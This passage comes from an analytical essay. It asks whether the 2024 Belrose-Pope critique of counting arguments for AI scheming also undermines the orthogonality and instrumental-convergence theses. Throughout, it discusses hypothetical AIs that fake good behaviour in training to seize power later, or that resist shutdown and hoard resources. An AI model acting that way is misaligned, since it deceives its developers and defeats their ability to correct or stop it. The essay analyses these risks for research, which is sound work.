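# Do the 2024 objections to counting arguments for scheming also defeat orthogonality and instrumental convergence?

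## Scheming, orthogonality and instrumental convergence as first argued

Much of the theoretical case for worrying about advanced AI rests on claims about what goals an AI might have and what it would do to reach them. Two older claims are the orthogonality thesis, that high intelligence can go together with almost any goal, and the instrumental convergence thesis, that agents with very different goals have reason to seek many of the same things, such as resources and their own continued operation. A newer argument concerns scheming, which means an AI behaving well in training in order to gain power later for goals of its own. It is a counting argument, an inference that the outcome will probably have some property because more of the possible outcomes have it.

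In February 2024 two machine-learning researchers, Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope, argued that the number of possible schemers gives no reason to expect one. Within weeks, they and Alex Turner, co-author of a set of theorems on power-seeking, raised related objections to the older theses of orthogonality and instrumental convergence. Whether the objections carry over depends on each argument's original assumptions, and people have stated all three arguments in more than one way.

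### Goals and training

An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal because it helps with something else. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) illustrates this with tax returns in *The Superintelligent Will*. Hardly anyone has a drive to file one, but people do because not filing would cause trouble that interferes with their other goals.

Most current AI systems are neural networks, mathematical functions with a very large number of adjustable parameters. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the standard training procedure, adjusts the parameters in small steps to reduce the network's errors, or to raise its reward where developers score its behaviour. Many settings of the parameters fit the same training data, but some of them overfit, meaning that the network reproduces its training examples and then does badly on new data. The solution training reaches depends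 partly on its inductive bias, which is its tendency to reach some solutions rather than others that fit the data equally well.

Goals are underdetermined in much the same way, because more than one goal can produce the behaviour that developers reward. In *Scheming AIs*, a report for the foundation Open Philanthropy, Joe Carlsmith (2023) considers a model rewarded for collecting gold coins within an episode (roughly, the period over which training pressures the model to optimise). A model that scores well might value gold coins, round gold things (if coins were the only ones it met in training), or the reward itself. It might also be a schemer, for example one that values paperclips over all future time and collects coins only because a good record in training is a route to power.

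To scheme, a model has to understand that it is in training and what training rewards. It also has to care about what happens after the episode and expect that scoring well now will later bring power to itself or other AIs. Carlsmith put the chance of scheming at about 25% for a goal-directed, situationally aware model somewhat better than human level and trained with the usual methods, and he acknowledged that this was a gut estimate.

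### The orthogonality thesis

Bostrom's argument for orthogonality is short. In numbered form it runs roughly as follows:

1. Intelligence, in the relevant sense, is skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning.
2. An agent can use such skill in the service of any final goal.
3. So more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal.

Because the first premise defines intelligence narrowly, the thesis does not depend on settling many disputes in moral philosophy. Derek Parfit described a man who cares about his future pains except those that fall on a Tuesday, and thought him irrational. Bostrom takes no stand on that, because the thesis requires only that such a man could still be an excellent planner. For the same reason, the thesis could survive the discovery of moral facts that move every fully rational agent, provided that an agent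 can plan superbly without the faculty needed to grasp them. Bostrom allows some exceptions. A very simple system may be unable to hold a complicated goal, and an intelligent mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might soon lose its intelligence.

This is the possibility reading of orthogonality, on which almost any level of intelligence could exist together with almost any final goal. A footnote in the 2012 paper restricts the thesis to logical possibility, so it does not imply that giving a superintelligence an arbitrary goal would be easy in practice. Yudkowsky's *Orthogonality Thesis*, a reference entry he edited with others, also states the thesis as a claim about what "can exist". The entry adds a strong form, on which pursuing a goal intelligently involves no difficulty beyond that of the goal itself.

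In *General purpose intelligence*, Stuart Armstrong defends a slightly narrower thesis, which excludes goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence and goals too complex for any agent to use. His main argument is that anyone who rejects the thesis has to name a goal that no efficient real-world algorithm could have, even if a whole society spent a million years and vast resources trying to build one. He then goes further than Bostrom and argues that if people can build superintelligent AIs at all, they can build them with more or less any goal, though this doesn't show which goals those AIs will probably have.

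The likelihood reading of orthogonality is the claim that an intelligent AI will probably have a goal unlike ours because most possible goals are unlike ours. The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow presents orthogonality this way in *Instrumental Divergence* when he reconstructs the argument for expecting catastrophe from AI. He also quotes Yudkowsky's 2008 description of a huge map of possible minds, with all of humanity inside one tiny circle. Yudkowsky used the map to warn against assuming that an AI will be like a person, but a reader can easily take it for a forecast, as if an AI's mind would be picked at random from the map.

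*A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, similarly argues that writers defend orthogonality as a theoretical possibility and then rely on a stronger claim, which exaggerates the chance of hostile AI. One example is Armstrong's remark that high intelligence puts "extremely little constraint" on final goals. The essay grants that he probably meant that few pairings of intelligence and goals are impossible, but argues that the remark reads more naturally as a claim about how likely those pairings are.

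The charge seems fair against some uses of the thesis and less fair against the 2012 paper. There, Bostrom says a superintelligence's origin could help predict its goals, because competent designers might engineer the goal they want, or a digital copy of a human brain might inherit human motives. Neither would make sense if he thought of goals as random draws. He does say that an AI that only calculates digits of pi is probably easier to build than one that values human welfare. This bears on likelihood, but his reason is that simple goals are easier to engineer, not that there are more inhuman goals.

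### The instrumental convergence thesis

The idea that very different agents would seek the same means appears earlier in Steve Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), published in conference proceedings in February 2008. Omohundro described "drives" towards self-improvement, self-protection and acquiring resources, among others. He used "drive" to mean a tendency that will be present in an advanced system unless its designers explicitly counteract it.

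Omohundro's best-known example is a robot whose goal is to play chess. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of his conference talk, he reasons that the robot will play no more chess if someone turns it off. Any action that lets this happen therefore has very low value by the robot's own standard, so the robot will act to prevent it. *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016) reduces this argument to a single sentence. The talk's argument about resources covers goals in general. He said AIs will want space, time, energy and matter because having more of these helps "for almost all goals".

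Bostrom gave the thesis the form that most later writers discuss:

1. For a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations, certain things raise the chance that an agent achieves its goal. They are survival, keeping one's final goals intact, better cognition, better technology and more resources.
2. The more intelligent an agent is, the more likely it is to recognise what would help it.
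3. So many intelligent agents are likely to pursue these things, even where their final goals differ greatly.

Bostrom adds several qualifications. An agent might change its own final goals to make a credible promise, or because storing part of them takes more resources than it is worth. An agent that arrives late may find that rivals have already taken the available resources. But Bostrom also thinks modest goals give less protection than one might expect. An agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips could, after making them, keep using resources to recheck the count, so long as this didn't require giving up anything it cared about. Gallow objects to the final step because a thing can be useful to have without being rational to pursue. He notes that being a billionaire would help him achieve his ends, but he is not at all likely to try to become one, given what he would have to give up.

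This thesis also has two readings. On the goal-by-goal reading, we examine a particular goal and find that it gives its holder reason to stay in operation and gain resources. The chess robot is an example. To make the argument, we need to describe the robot's goal and circumstances, but we don't need to know how many other goals there are or what share of them resemble chess. We can't use this argument to draw conclusions about an AI whose goal nobody knows.

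On the majority reading, most goals in some set give such reasons, so that an AI will probably have them. This is the reading that promises a forecast, and Bostrom presents it as an advantage of convergence that one may be able to predict parts of a superintelligence's behaviour while knowing "virtually nothing" about its final goals. His wording shifts between "a wide range" of goals and "almost any" goal, and the difference matters. A wide range could still be a small share of all the goals there are. Only something like "almost any" supports a prediction about an unknown goal, and then only if the unknown goal is a fairly typical member of the set. (The power-seeking theorems of later years were partly an attempt to say exactly what "most" means.)

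### How the two theses combine into a case for catastrophe

Orthogonality alone predicts nothing very alarming. One of Bostrom's imaginary agents wants only to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, and it is not obvious why anyone should fear it. Convergence supplies the reason: more resources would help with the counting, people are a possible obstacle to it, and people also consist of usable matter. Put together, the case runs as follows:

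1. Superintelligent AI may arrive, and humans would be unable to control it.
2. Unless its makers take special care, its final goal will probably be one that humans do not share.
3. Most such goals would give it reason to acquire resources without limit and to remove threats to itself.
4. So without special care the likely result is a catastrophe for humanity.

Published versions of the argument for existential risk from AI differ in how much they spell out. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, reduce the standard argument to two premises, the loss of control to superintelligence and the orthogonality thesis. They object that the first premise requires general intelligence and the second merely instrumental intelligence, so the two cannot be combined. Katja Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, sets out a fuller version before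 criticising it. In her version, superhuman systems are likely to be goal-directed, achieving their goals would likely be about as bad for humans as an empty universe, and such systems would be able to take control of the future.

Grace's second step relies on the two theses. It cites "most goals producing convergent incentives for controlling everything", which is the majority reading, and it treats "randomly aberrant" goals as probably fatal. It also rests on the claims that nobody knows a reliable procedure for giving an AI a chosen goal, and that goals that are useful in the short run but disastrous later, such as maximising a company's revenue, look easy to find. A person could accept both claims without assigning probabilities to goals by counting them.

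The strength of the conclusion depends on which readings are combined. The possibility reading of orthogonality and the goal-by-goal reading of convergence together imply that a superintelligence devoted to the digits of pi could exist, and that it would be dangerous if it did. This is close to Bostrom's 2012 conclusion that we "cannot blithely assume" that a superintelligence would have humane values or leave human interests alone. That is a reason for caution, but it includes no estimate of how likely a dangerous system is.

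The bolder conclusion, that catastrophe is the "default outcome" (a phrase Gallow quotes from Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*), requires an assumption about which desires an AI is likely to have. For the sake of argument, Gallow supposes that the AI's desires are a random sample from all possible desires. He remarks in passing that this is open to doubt, since training an AI for some task might well make it more likely to want to do that task.

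### Carlsmith's counting argument

Carlsmith's argument about scheming derives partly from this one. He describes it as an extension of the basic worry that aligned goals are a narrow target and misaligned goals a broad class. He also argues that the basic worry is insufficient by itself, using an example from Ben Garfinkel. Most arrangements of car parts are not a car, but people can still build cars because they do not arrange the parts at random. Anyone who argues from the breadth of the misaligned class therefore has to explain why training would not be selective enough to produce aligned goals.

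The counting argument tries to explain this by granting that training does select, and selects hard, for models that get high reward. What Carlsmith calls the strict form goes like this:

1. A non-schemer needs a fairly specific goal to get high reward. It has to value the gold coins, something that tracks them closely, or the reward.
2. A schemer can have any of a very wide range of long-term goals and still get high reward, assuming that scheming is a good strategy for reaching them.
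3. So there are "more" high-reward schemers than high-reward non-schemers.
4. So, other things equal, SGD should be expected to select a schemer.

The second premise is instrumental convergence applied to a model in training. Whether the model's goal is paperclips, staples or happiness, it has the same reason to behave well for now. The fourth step infers that we should expect scheming from the number of goals that would lead to it.

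Carlsmith explains the strict form but does not endorse it, because of that fourth step. The step would hold if SGD were equally likely to select any individual high-reward model, but schemers and non-schemers differ in ways that might affect which models it selects. He also doubts that we should treat all these models alike just because we do not know which ones SGD favours. He gives the example of Bob, who is going out to eat where there are ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one. If we do not know which cuisine Bob prefers, it is tempting to spread our bets over cuisines rather than restaurants, since a preference for Mexican food would lead him to a Mexican restaurant however few there were. The number of restaurants still matters somewhat, because a cuisine with more restaurants is more likely to have a very good one, but it no longer determines the odds by itself.

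Carlsmith also supposes that there are 2^100 schemer-like goals for every other goal, a ratio he made up, and that each step of gradient descent can cut the space of candidate goals at least in half. A hundred halvings cancel that ratio, so SGD would favor a non-schemer if the benefit of having one is worth 100 extra steps of training. A very large training run may contain more than a million steps, a figure he takes from an informal conversation and says he has not checked. An enormous ratio therefore need not be hard to overcome, but SGD will overcome it only if some difference between the models favors the non-schemer, since both kinds score well by stipulation. Carlsmith's main candidate for that difference is the extra reasoning a schemer has to do about its long-term plans and its chances of escape.

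The argument he does give weight to is the hazy counting argument:

1. There seem to be "lots of ways" for a model to end up a schemer and still get high reward, if scheming is a good strategy.
2. So, without some strong further account of why training will not select a schemer, the possibility deserves substantial weight.

The number of goals still matters here, but less directly. A model might also behave well in training because it wants the laboratory's staff to get pay rises, but Carlsmith would not give that hypothesis much weight merely because nobody had ruled it out. He gives scheming more weight because so many different goals lead to it, though he does not say how much more. He calls the argument "unprincipled and informal", and suspects that its appeal to him may come partly from spending time among people who take scheming seriously.

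### Three questions for each argument

A counting argument could count goals, trained models or settings of a network's parameters, and the totals need not agree, since many settings can produce the same behaviour. Carlsmith notes that the space of possible goals seems to be infinite. Strictly, comparing sets of goals then requires a measure, a rule that assigns sizes to the sets, and different measures can give different majorities. A network on a real computer has a finite number of parameter settings, so a literal count of those is possible.

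The strict counting argument for scheming includes an explicit step from a count of possibilities to a probability. Whether orthogonality and instrumental convergence include such a step depends on how we read them, so a critic who attacks the step first has to show that they contain it. One familiar way to justify the step is the principle of indifference, which assigns possibilities equal probability when we know of nothing that favours one over another.

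For scheming, that probability would have to come from SGD, whose inductive bias researchers can study. The older theses of orthogonality and instrumental convergence did not assume any particular training method. Omohundro meant his conclusions to hold for neural nets, theorem provers and genetic algorithms, and no single process gives all of those systems their goals.

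## The February 2024 objections to counting schemers

Belrose and Pope's essay *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024), published on the blog AI Optimists, raises two objections to the step from a count to a probability in Carlsmith's argument. The first is a parody that applies the same reasoning to a question researchers have already settled and gets the wrong answer. The second rejects the principle of indifference itself. The parody depends on facts about how neural networks learn, so it works only where those facts hold. The objection to indifference, if it succeeds, applies to any argument that gets its probabilities from that principle.

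Belrose and Pope reject the counting argument and some related ones, then put the chance that scheming will emerge spontaneously in future AI systems at perhaps 0.1% or less. Carlsmith's figure, for a narrower class of models, was 25%.

### The overfitting parody

Belrose and Pope give the parody the same four steps as the strict counting argument:

1. A network has to compute a fairly specific function in order to generalise, which means doing well on data outside its training set.
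2. A network that overfits can do almost anything on that data.
3. So there are "more" networks that overfit than networks that generalise.
4. So, other things equal, we should expect SGD to select one that overfits.

Many researchers believed something close to this before the rise of deep learning, when they commonly assumed that a model with more parameters than data points would overfit. In the usual curve-fitting illustration, infinitely many polynomials of order ten or higher pass through ten points, and almost all of them are useless for predicting an eleventh.

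To put numbers on the parody, Belrose and Pope use an experiment in which Caballero and colleagues (2022) trained a network on four-digit addition. Each of the two numbers can take 10,000 values, which makes 10,000² = 100,000,000 possible problems. The sums run from 0 to 19,998, so there are 19,999 possible answers. Since a function can pair any problem with any answer, the number of possible functions is

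19,999^100,000,000 ≈ 1.10 × 10^430,100,828.

The training set contained 992 problems. A function that gets all of those right can still give any answer to the other 99,999,008, so the number of functions that fit the training data perfectly is

19,999^99,999,008 ≈ 2.75 × 10^430,096,561.

Almost none of these functions can add. One picked at random would have a 1 in 19,999 chance of getting each remaining problem right, or about 5,000 correct answers out of nearly 100 million. Belrose and Pope report that the share of functions scoring above 50% on unseen problems was too small for standard high-precision software to compute. Logarithms give an estimate of roughly one in 10^185,000,000. If SGD picked at random from the functions that fit, nobody would ever see a network learn to add from 992 examples, but the trained networks did generalise.

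The parody also implies that bigger networks should generalise worse, because a bigger network can represent more functions and most of the extra ones are bad. But Belrose and Pope report that wider networks usually generalise better than narrow ones and never worse, at least when researchers scale the starting parameters and the learning rate to suit the width.

Tom Goldstein and colleagues had already produced evidence that real networks can represent the bad functions, which counts against saving the reasoning by excluding those functions from the count. They trained classifiers on a task with two classes and added a term to the training objective that rewarded wrong answers on a separate set of examples. The resulting "poisoned" networks got nearly every training example right but scored below 53% on fresh test data, where guessing gives 50%. A network trained with ordinary SGD fitted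 the training data perfectly and scored 98.5% on the test data. The poisoned networks were usually close to the ordinary ones in parameter space, so SGD reaches good solutions even though many bad ones are nearby.

This shows that bad solutions exist, but not how much of the parameter space they take up, and the replies to the essay were largely about that question. Goldstein and colleagues found these solutions by running SGD on an objective that rewarded bad behaviour, so the result offers no reassurance about cases where developers reward the wrong thing by mistake.

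The parody does refute the inference from "more possible networks have this property" to "training will probably produce one that has it". Keeping the conclusion about schemers requires a further premise that doesn't equally support the conclusion about overfitting. Carlsmith had already declined to endorse the strict form of the argument because of this step. Belrose and Pope think his hazy form fails in the same way. In their parody of it, there seem to be many ways for a network to overfit and still do well in training, so the possibility of overfitting deserves substantial weight unless someone explains why training won't select it. Many researchers did give it substantial weight, and the evidence went against them.

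### The principle of indifference

Belrose and Pope trace both failures to the principle of indifference. They argue that its apparent success with coins and dice doesn't support it, because people make dice to land on each side equally often, and if ordinary coins were biased, we would use some other household object to make random choices.

The principle also gives conflicting answers depending on how we divide up the possibilities. A die tumbling through the air can have any orientation, and if we spread probability evenly over orientations, we should expect dice to land on their corners much more often than they do. If we instead recognise only two possibilities, that an event happens or that it doesn't, we give every event a probability of 50%, including scheming, without counting any goals.

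The best-known example, which Belrose and Pope mention in a footnote, is a puzzle that the French mathematician Joseph Bertrand published in 1889. Take a circle of radius 1 and draw an equilateral triangle inside it with its corners on the circle. Then draw a chord, a straight line between two points on the circle, at random. How likely is the chord to be longer than a side of the triangle? A chord whose midpoint is at distance d from the centre has length 2√(1 − d²), and each side of the triangle has length √3, so the chord is longer exactly when d is less than 1/2. There are at least three ways to be indifferent about the chord:

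- We can spread probability evenly over its endpoints. Put one end at a corner of the triangle. The three corners divide the circle into equal arcs, and the chord is longer than a side only if its other end falls on the arc opposite. The probability is 1/3.
- We can spread probability evenly over the chord's distance from the centre. The distance can be anything from 0 to 1, and it has to be below 1/2. The probability is 1/2.
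- We can spread probability evenly over the places inside the circle where the midpoint might be. It has to fall within a smaller circle of radius 1/2, which has a quarter of the area. The probability is 1/4.

The words "at random" do not specify which of these ways of choosing a chord to use. If we knew how somebody produced the chords, for example by spinning a pointer twice to choose the endpoints, we could answer the question, but our answer would come from knowing the procedure. The counting argument for scheming has the same gap, since counting goals, functions or parameter settings can give different probabilities, and the procedure we would need to know about is SGD.

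Belrose and Pope conclude that the principle is invalid in general, and say that its paradoxes have convinced most philosophers of this. They cite the philosopher Michael Huemer, who makes the slightly weaker claim that declaring the principle false is "probably the dominant response" to the paradoxes. Huemer himself tries to rescue the principle.

### Whether goals come before behaviour

Huemer proposes applying the principle only to variables that are basic in the order of explanation. If X explains Y, we may start out indifferent about X, but we must then derive our probabilities for Y from those for X. Bas van Fraassen's cube factory, another puzzle that Belrose and Pope mention, illustrates this. A factory makes cubes with sides of up to one metre, and we want to know how likely a cube is to have sides shorter than half a metre. Indifference about the length gives 1/2, while indifference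 about the volume gives 1/8, because a cube with half-metre sides has a volume of one eighth of a cubic metre. If the machine has a setting for length and the volume results from it, then under Huemer's rule we should use the length.

This rule could break the parallel between the parody and the argument for scheming. If an AI's goal explains its behaviour, we could apply indifference to goals, which the argument for scheming needs, but not to a network's behaviour on new data, which the parody needs. Belrose and Pope do not accept Huemer's view, but they consider it the most plausible way to save the counting argument, so they also argue against applying it to goals. Belrose explained in the comments that this part of the essay is a fallback, so anyone who already rejects indifference doesn't need it.

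Belrose and Pope call their target goal realism, the view that an AI has a true underlying goal which explains its behaviour. Some discussions of scheming suggest this view by treating an AI as a "goal slot" plus a "goal-achieving engine" that would smoothly pursue any new goal put in the slot. Carlsmith used these phrases to describe how other people talk. Belrose and Pope favour goal reductionism, the view that training gives a network many habits, which different situations activate, and that people may find it useful to sum these up by saying the network has a goal.

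As part of its case, "Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom" quotes Beren Millidge, who points out that a system able to pursue any goal has to carry information that is useless for its current one and forgo shortcuts that work only for the task at hand. Cleanly separating a system's goal from the machinery that pursues it is therefore inefficient, and we shouldn't expect it by default.

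Belrose and Pope also argue that a system can contain an explicit objective without pursuing it flexibly. For example, a hospital planning system might ask a language model for N operation plans, score each one with a classifier trained to predict malpractice lawsuits, and pick the plan with the lowest score. As N grows, they expect the system to pick stupid plans, such as telling staff to clean the operating room constantly and never operate, rather than increasingly cunning ones, such as blackmailing the administrator into cancelling all surgery. The classifier learned to separate safe plans from risky ones by fairly simple features, and the plans with extreme scores will exaggerate those features.

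This seems right for the planner Belrose and Pope describe, but that planner doesn't understand its own situation and does only one round of search. They concede in a footnote that real inner optimisers are very unlikely to look like this, but maintain that the core dynamics would be similar. That claim is harder to accept for a system that can reason about how the classifier works, which is the sort of system people worry about.

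Belrose and Pope's last comparison is with the philosopher Jerry Fodor's attack on the theory of natural selection. Where small black dots are nearly always flies, a frog that aims at dots catches as many flies as a frog that aims at flies, so natural selection cannot favour one over the other. Fodor thought this was a serious problem for the theory. Following the philosopher Alex Rosenberg, they reply that there is no precise fact about which one a frog is aiming at. Evolution only had to produce frogs that behave well in the situations they are likely to meet, and Belrose and Pope think SGD's task is similarly easy.

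But the two descriptions of the frog imply different behavior in a room with black dots and no flies. The worry about scheming concerns a similar situation, in which a network gets an opportunity to gain power that never came up in training. A reductionist can express this worry without mentioning inner goals, by asking which habits will dominate in unfamiliar situations. Belrose and Pope list this among the major questions their view leaves open. So goal reductionism, if correct, removes one justification for counting goals, but it isn't enough to predict what a network will do.

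Carlsmith wasn't persuaded that goals explain so little. If he buys a flight to New York because he wants to go there, he has both the goal and the plan in mind, so the goal seems to be a real part of the explanation. He thought AIs that plan as strategically as people do would have goals in this fairly robust sense. He granted that if AIs had goals only in a weaker sense, scheming would be a much stranger hypothesis. He also saw little reason to accept Huemer's restriction, so he wasn't sure how much the question of realism mattered.

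### Functions, programs and parameter settings

Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic, agreed that the reasoning in the parody is bad but disagreed about why. He argued that it counts functions when it should count the ways of implementing them, and that counting implementations does not predict overfitting.

His example is a set of data points on a straight line. An enormous number of programs compute the line, because one can add comments or other junk to the shortest such program without changing its output. So there are many ways to learn the line, although there appears to be only one, compared with a great many ways to memorise the points and do something arbitrary elsewhere.

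Some invented figures show how large this effect can be. Suppose every program is a string of 10,000 bits, and that specifying the line takes 100 bits while storing the data points in a table takes 1,000. A program for the line has 9,900 bits left over, which can be anything, so 2^9,900 programs compute the line. A program with the table has 9,000 bits left over, so there are only 2^9,000 such programs, even if each setting of those bits gives different arbitrary answers for new points. A program picked at random from all of these is therefore 2^900 times as likely to compute the line as to memorise the points, although the line is a single function and the functions that memorise vastly outnumber it.

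For Hubinger, counting and simplicity are closely connected, because a function that takes fewer bits to specify leaves more bits free. The standard formal version is Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of prediction in which every possible program gets a weight that halves with each additional bit of length. Belrose objected that this weighting is a substantial assumption, not a form of indifference. Hubinger answered that it follows from treating each bit as equally likely to be 0 or 1.

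Belrose's more important objection was that neural networks do not search over programs of different lengths. SGD adjusts the parameters of a circuit whose structure, size and running time are fixed, and no physical computer can carry out Solomonoff induction, so she saw no reason to expect conclusions about Solomonoff induction to hold for SGD. Hubinger replied that she had misread him. He said he had used the formalism to expose an error in the essay and would gladly count actual parameter settings instead, but nobody understands that space well enough to do so effectively.

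The two sides also disagreed about what Hubinger had been counting before. *How likely is deceptive alignment?* (2022), the transcript of one of his talks, gives the example of networks that can fit their training data by sorting objects by either colour or shape. They consistently learn colour, so inductive bias decides between two solutions that do equally well in training. But Hubinger also counts types of model, which he names after religious figures. He says there is essentially one Christ, a model with its developers' goals built in, and several Martin Luthers, models that use a text to learn what those goals are. The schemers are the Blaise Pascals, which obey for the sake of what they will get later.

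A critic in the comments replied that "one Christ" makes no sense as a count of parameter settings, because many different settings produce the same behaviour. Hubinger said he had been explaining the idea at a very high level. When someone at the talk asked which space he meant, he had answered that he usually meant either parameters or functions, and that the mapping between them was "pretty close" to one-to-one. That answer is hard to reconcile with his later reply to the parody, because if each function had about the same number of settings, counting settings would predict overfitting just as counting functions does.

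Turner agreed with Hubinger that it is a mistake to count functions, and said that a draft of Belrose and Pope's essay had explained this more clearly than the published version. But he drew a harsher conclusion, that if nobody understands parameter space well enough to count in it, nobody has yet made a sound counting argument about it. To repair the argument, someone would have to estimate what volume of parameter space leads to scheming and what volume doesn't, which Turner considers much harder than counting functions. Until someone did so, he would treat the existing arguments as approximately zero evidence. Belrose did not want to limit the objection to functions, because she rejects the principle of indifference in any space. She would assign probabilities using the distribution from which developers draw a network's starting parameters, which she doesn't regard as a counting argument.

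Hubinger seems to be right about why the parody fails, so the parody doesn't refute every counting argument. But his correction also removes the most obvious reason to think that schemers are the majority, which was that many different goals lead to scheming. We can't infer from the number of goals how many parameter settings correspond to each one.

A count weighted towards simplicity might still favour schemers. Nearly any long-term goal can motivate good behaviour in training, so a schemer could have a very simple goal, whereas a non-schemer needs one that fits the task. How much this favours schemers depends on what "simple" means. Hubinger measures simplicity by the length of the code needed to write an algorithm down. Carlsmith distinguishes this from what he calls parameter simplicity, which depends on how many of a network's parameters the algorithm uses.

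Belrose and Pope consider the term too ambiguous to support the argument, and they parody this argument too. A network that overfits could give the same answer to everything outside its training set, which looks simpler than answering correctly. This parody is weaker than the original because, as Carlsmith replied, fitting one set of data and then switching to a completely different rule does not seem simple.

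Belrose and Pope also claim that the known biases of neural networks count against scheming. Deep networks behave like collections of shallower ones, which would struggle to implement long chains of if-then reasoning. Networks are also biased towards functions whose outputs change little as their inputs change, while a schemer has to change its behaviour dramatically when it notices subtle signs of a real chance to escape. They mention these points only briefly and leave a fuller treatment to a later post. If these points are correct, they are evidence that SGD disfavours schemers, whereas the parody is only a reason to reject an argument for expecting them.

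### Carlsmith's defence of the hazy argument

Carlsmith replied by asking what we should believe while we know little about what SGD favours. He returned to the example of Bob, who is going out to eat, and supposed that Bob's town has a thousand Chinese restaurants, a hundred Mexican restaurants and one Indian restaurant. If this is all we know, Carlsmith thinks we should put a "hefty" probability on Bob going to a Chinese restaurant.

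Now suppose we learn that on an outing the week before, Bob played golf because he likes it better, though the town has a thousand cinemas, a hundred golf courses and one escape room. Counting would have misled us about that outing. Carlsmith does not think this should change our view of the restaurant much, and he sees overfitting the same way. It was reasonable to give overfitting substantial weight before anyone had looked, and the discovery that SGD avoids it need not be much evidence about schemers.

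The success of deep learning would be some evidence against scheming if networks that generalise and non-schemers shared a property that SGD prefers and schemers lack. Carlsmith could not find such a property in the essay. One candidate is that SGD prefers models that behave similarly on training and test data, but a schemer could satisfy this, since it pursues the same goal on both and has the same reason to perform well. This is a good reply to anyone who treats the success of deep learning as direct evidence against scheming, because a capable schemer would pass the held-out test that exposes an overfitted network.

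Counting is easier to justify for restaurants than for goals, though. Restaurants need customers, so a thousand Chinese restaurants in a town are evidence that people there like Chinese food. Whether SGD favours a kind of goal has no effect on how many possible goals of that kind there are. If we set aside what we know about towns and appetites, it is much less clear that the count should change what we expect.

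Carlsmith also asked what the critics would use instead of indifference. He gave the example of a town of a thousand people, one of whom is a murderer. A starting estimate of roughly one in a thousand that Mortimer P. Snodgrass is the murderer seems natural, even though nobody designed the town to work like a die. Carlsmith thought that people who reject indifference need to explain cases like this before they can say why similar reasoning fails for schemers. Belrose said she hoped to write separately about the principle. One possible answer is that a town is already divided into people, and we know that one of them is the murderer. A space of goals has no such natural division, so unlike the town, it is open to Bertrand's problem.

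Belrose and Pope replied in the comments that the hazy argument differs little from the strict one. The strict argument at least specifies which random process it concerns. If the process that gives an AI its goals is more complicated, they said, we should be less willing to assume that its results are evenly spread.

None of this explains how they arrived at 0.1%. If we reject an argument for scheming, we return to the probability we would have assigned without it, which might not be low. (Belrose later said that by "no evidence" they meant a negligible amount.) A figure as small as theirs needs further support, such as their claims about the biases of neural networks. Carlsmith found those claims much more interesting than the debate about indifference. He wrote that if there is good evidence that SGD disfavours schemers, it can quickly outweigh any probability we got from a count.

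Turner's claim was narrower, covering only networks trained to predict text and then lightly adjusted with human feedback. He excluded systems deliberately trained to act as autonomous agents, and he said he was not arguing that alignment is easy. Carlsmith's estimate was for goal-directed models trained on varied tasks with long horizons, so he and Turner could both be right.

### Measuring parameter-space volume

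Hubinger's reply raises the empirical question of whether SGD tends to find the behaviours that occupy the most parameter space. Mingard, Valle-Pérez, Skalse and colleagues (2021) had already studied this in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler? Well, almost*. They compared two probabilities for a given function. The first is the chance that training a network with SGD from a random start produces that function. The second is the chance that a network with randomly drawn parameters computes it, given that the network fits the training data. This second probability is the function's share of the parameter-space volume that fits the data.

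In one of their main experiments, the networks sorted images of handwritten digits into two classes after training on 10,000 examples. The researchers identified each function by the labels it gave to 100 test images, which allows 2^100, or about 10^30, different functions. They estimated the SGD probabilities by training networks a very large number of times. For the other probabilities, they used the neural network Gaussian process, a mathematical approximation for very wide networks that describes how likely random parameters are to produce each function. They could not estimate these by drawing parameters at random, because a random network almost never fits 10,000 examples.

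The two probabilities correlated closely, and both were far higher for functions that made few errors on the test images. Training details such as the choice of optimiser had a smaller effect. This supports Hubinger's diagnosis of the parody. Although most functions that fit the data generalise badly, those that generalise well take up most of the parameter space that fits the data. Belrose had proposed the Gaussian process to Hubinger as a realistic basis for his argument. He said this was exactly the sort of counting argument he liked, but warned that it is hard to connect such low-level properties to something like deception.

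Adam Scherlis and Belrose (2025) take a more direct approach in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*. They change a trained network's parameters in a random direction until its behaviour differs by more than a chosen amount. They repeat this in many directions and use the distances to estimate the volume of the region around the network in which behaviour stays roughly the same.

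Estimating the volume is difficult because the space has so many dimensions. In a space with n dimensions, a direction that extends twice as far contributes 2^n times as much volume. For a network with a million parameters, that is a factor of about 10^301,030. A few rare directions can therefore account for nearly all of the volume, and random sampling will almost certainly miss them. Scherlis and Belrose found that earlier methods underestimate the volume by millions of orders of magnitude. They greatly reduced the error, but did not eliminate it, by using gradient information from the optimiser to sample promising directions more often and then correcting for the uneven sampling.

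Using this method, Scherlis and Belrose found that networks which generalise badly occupy smaller regions than networks which generalise well. This fits Goldstein and colleagues' finding that poisoned networks exist close to good ones but are unlikely to turn up by chance. Scherlis and Belrose also express a region's probability as information, with a probability of 2^−k corresponding to k bits. The number of bits rises as a language model trains, as expected if the model is acquiring more specific behaviour.

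Neither study compares schemers with non-schemers. Both define a region of parameter space by how networks behave on chosen data, so a schemer that behaves well on that data would fall in the same region as a model with no hidden aims. To separate them, researchers would need inputs on which the two behave differently, such as a convincing opportunity to escape. Scherlis and Belrose's method would also need a schemer to start from, and it would then measure only the region around that one network.

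## Carrying the objections to the orthogonality thesis

People were criticising the orthogonality thesis long before the debate over counting arguments for scheming. Their usual complaint was that its supporters defend it as a claim about which minds are possible, then rely on it as a claim about which minds are likely. Belrose had made this complaint in 2023. When she returned to the thesis in March 2024, she could draw on her essay with Pope to explain more exactly what goes wrong in the step from possible to likely.

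### The complaint before 2024

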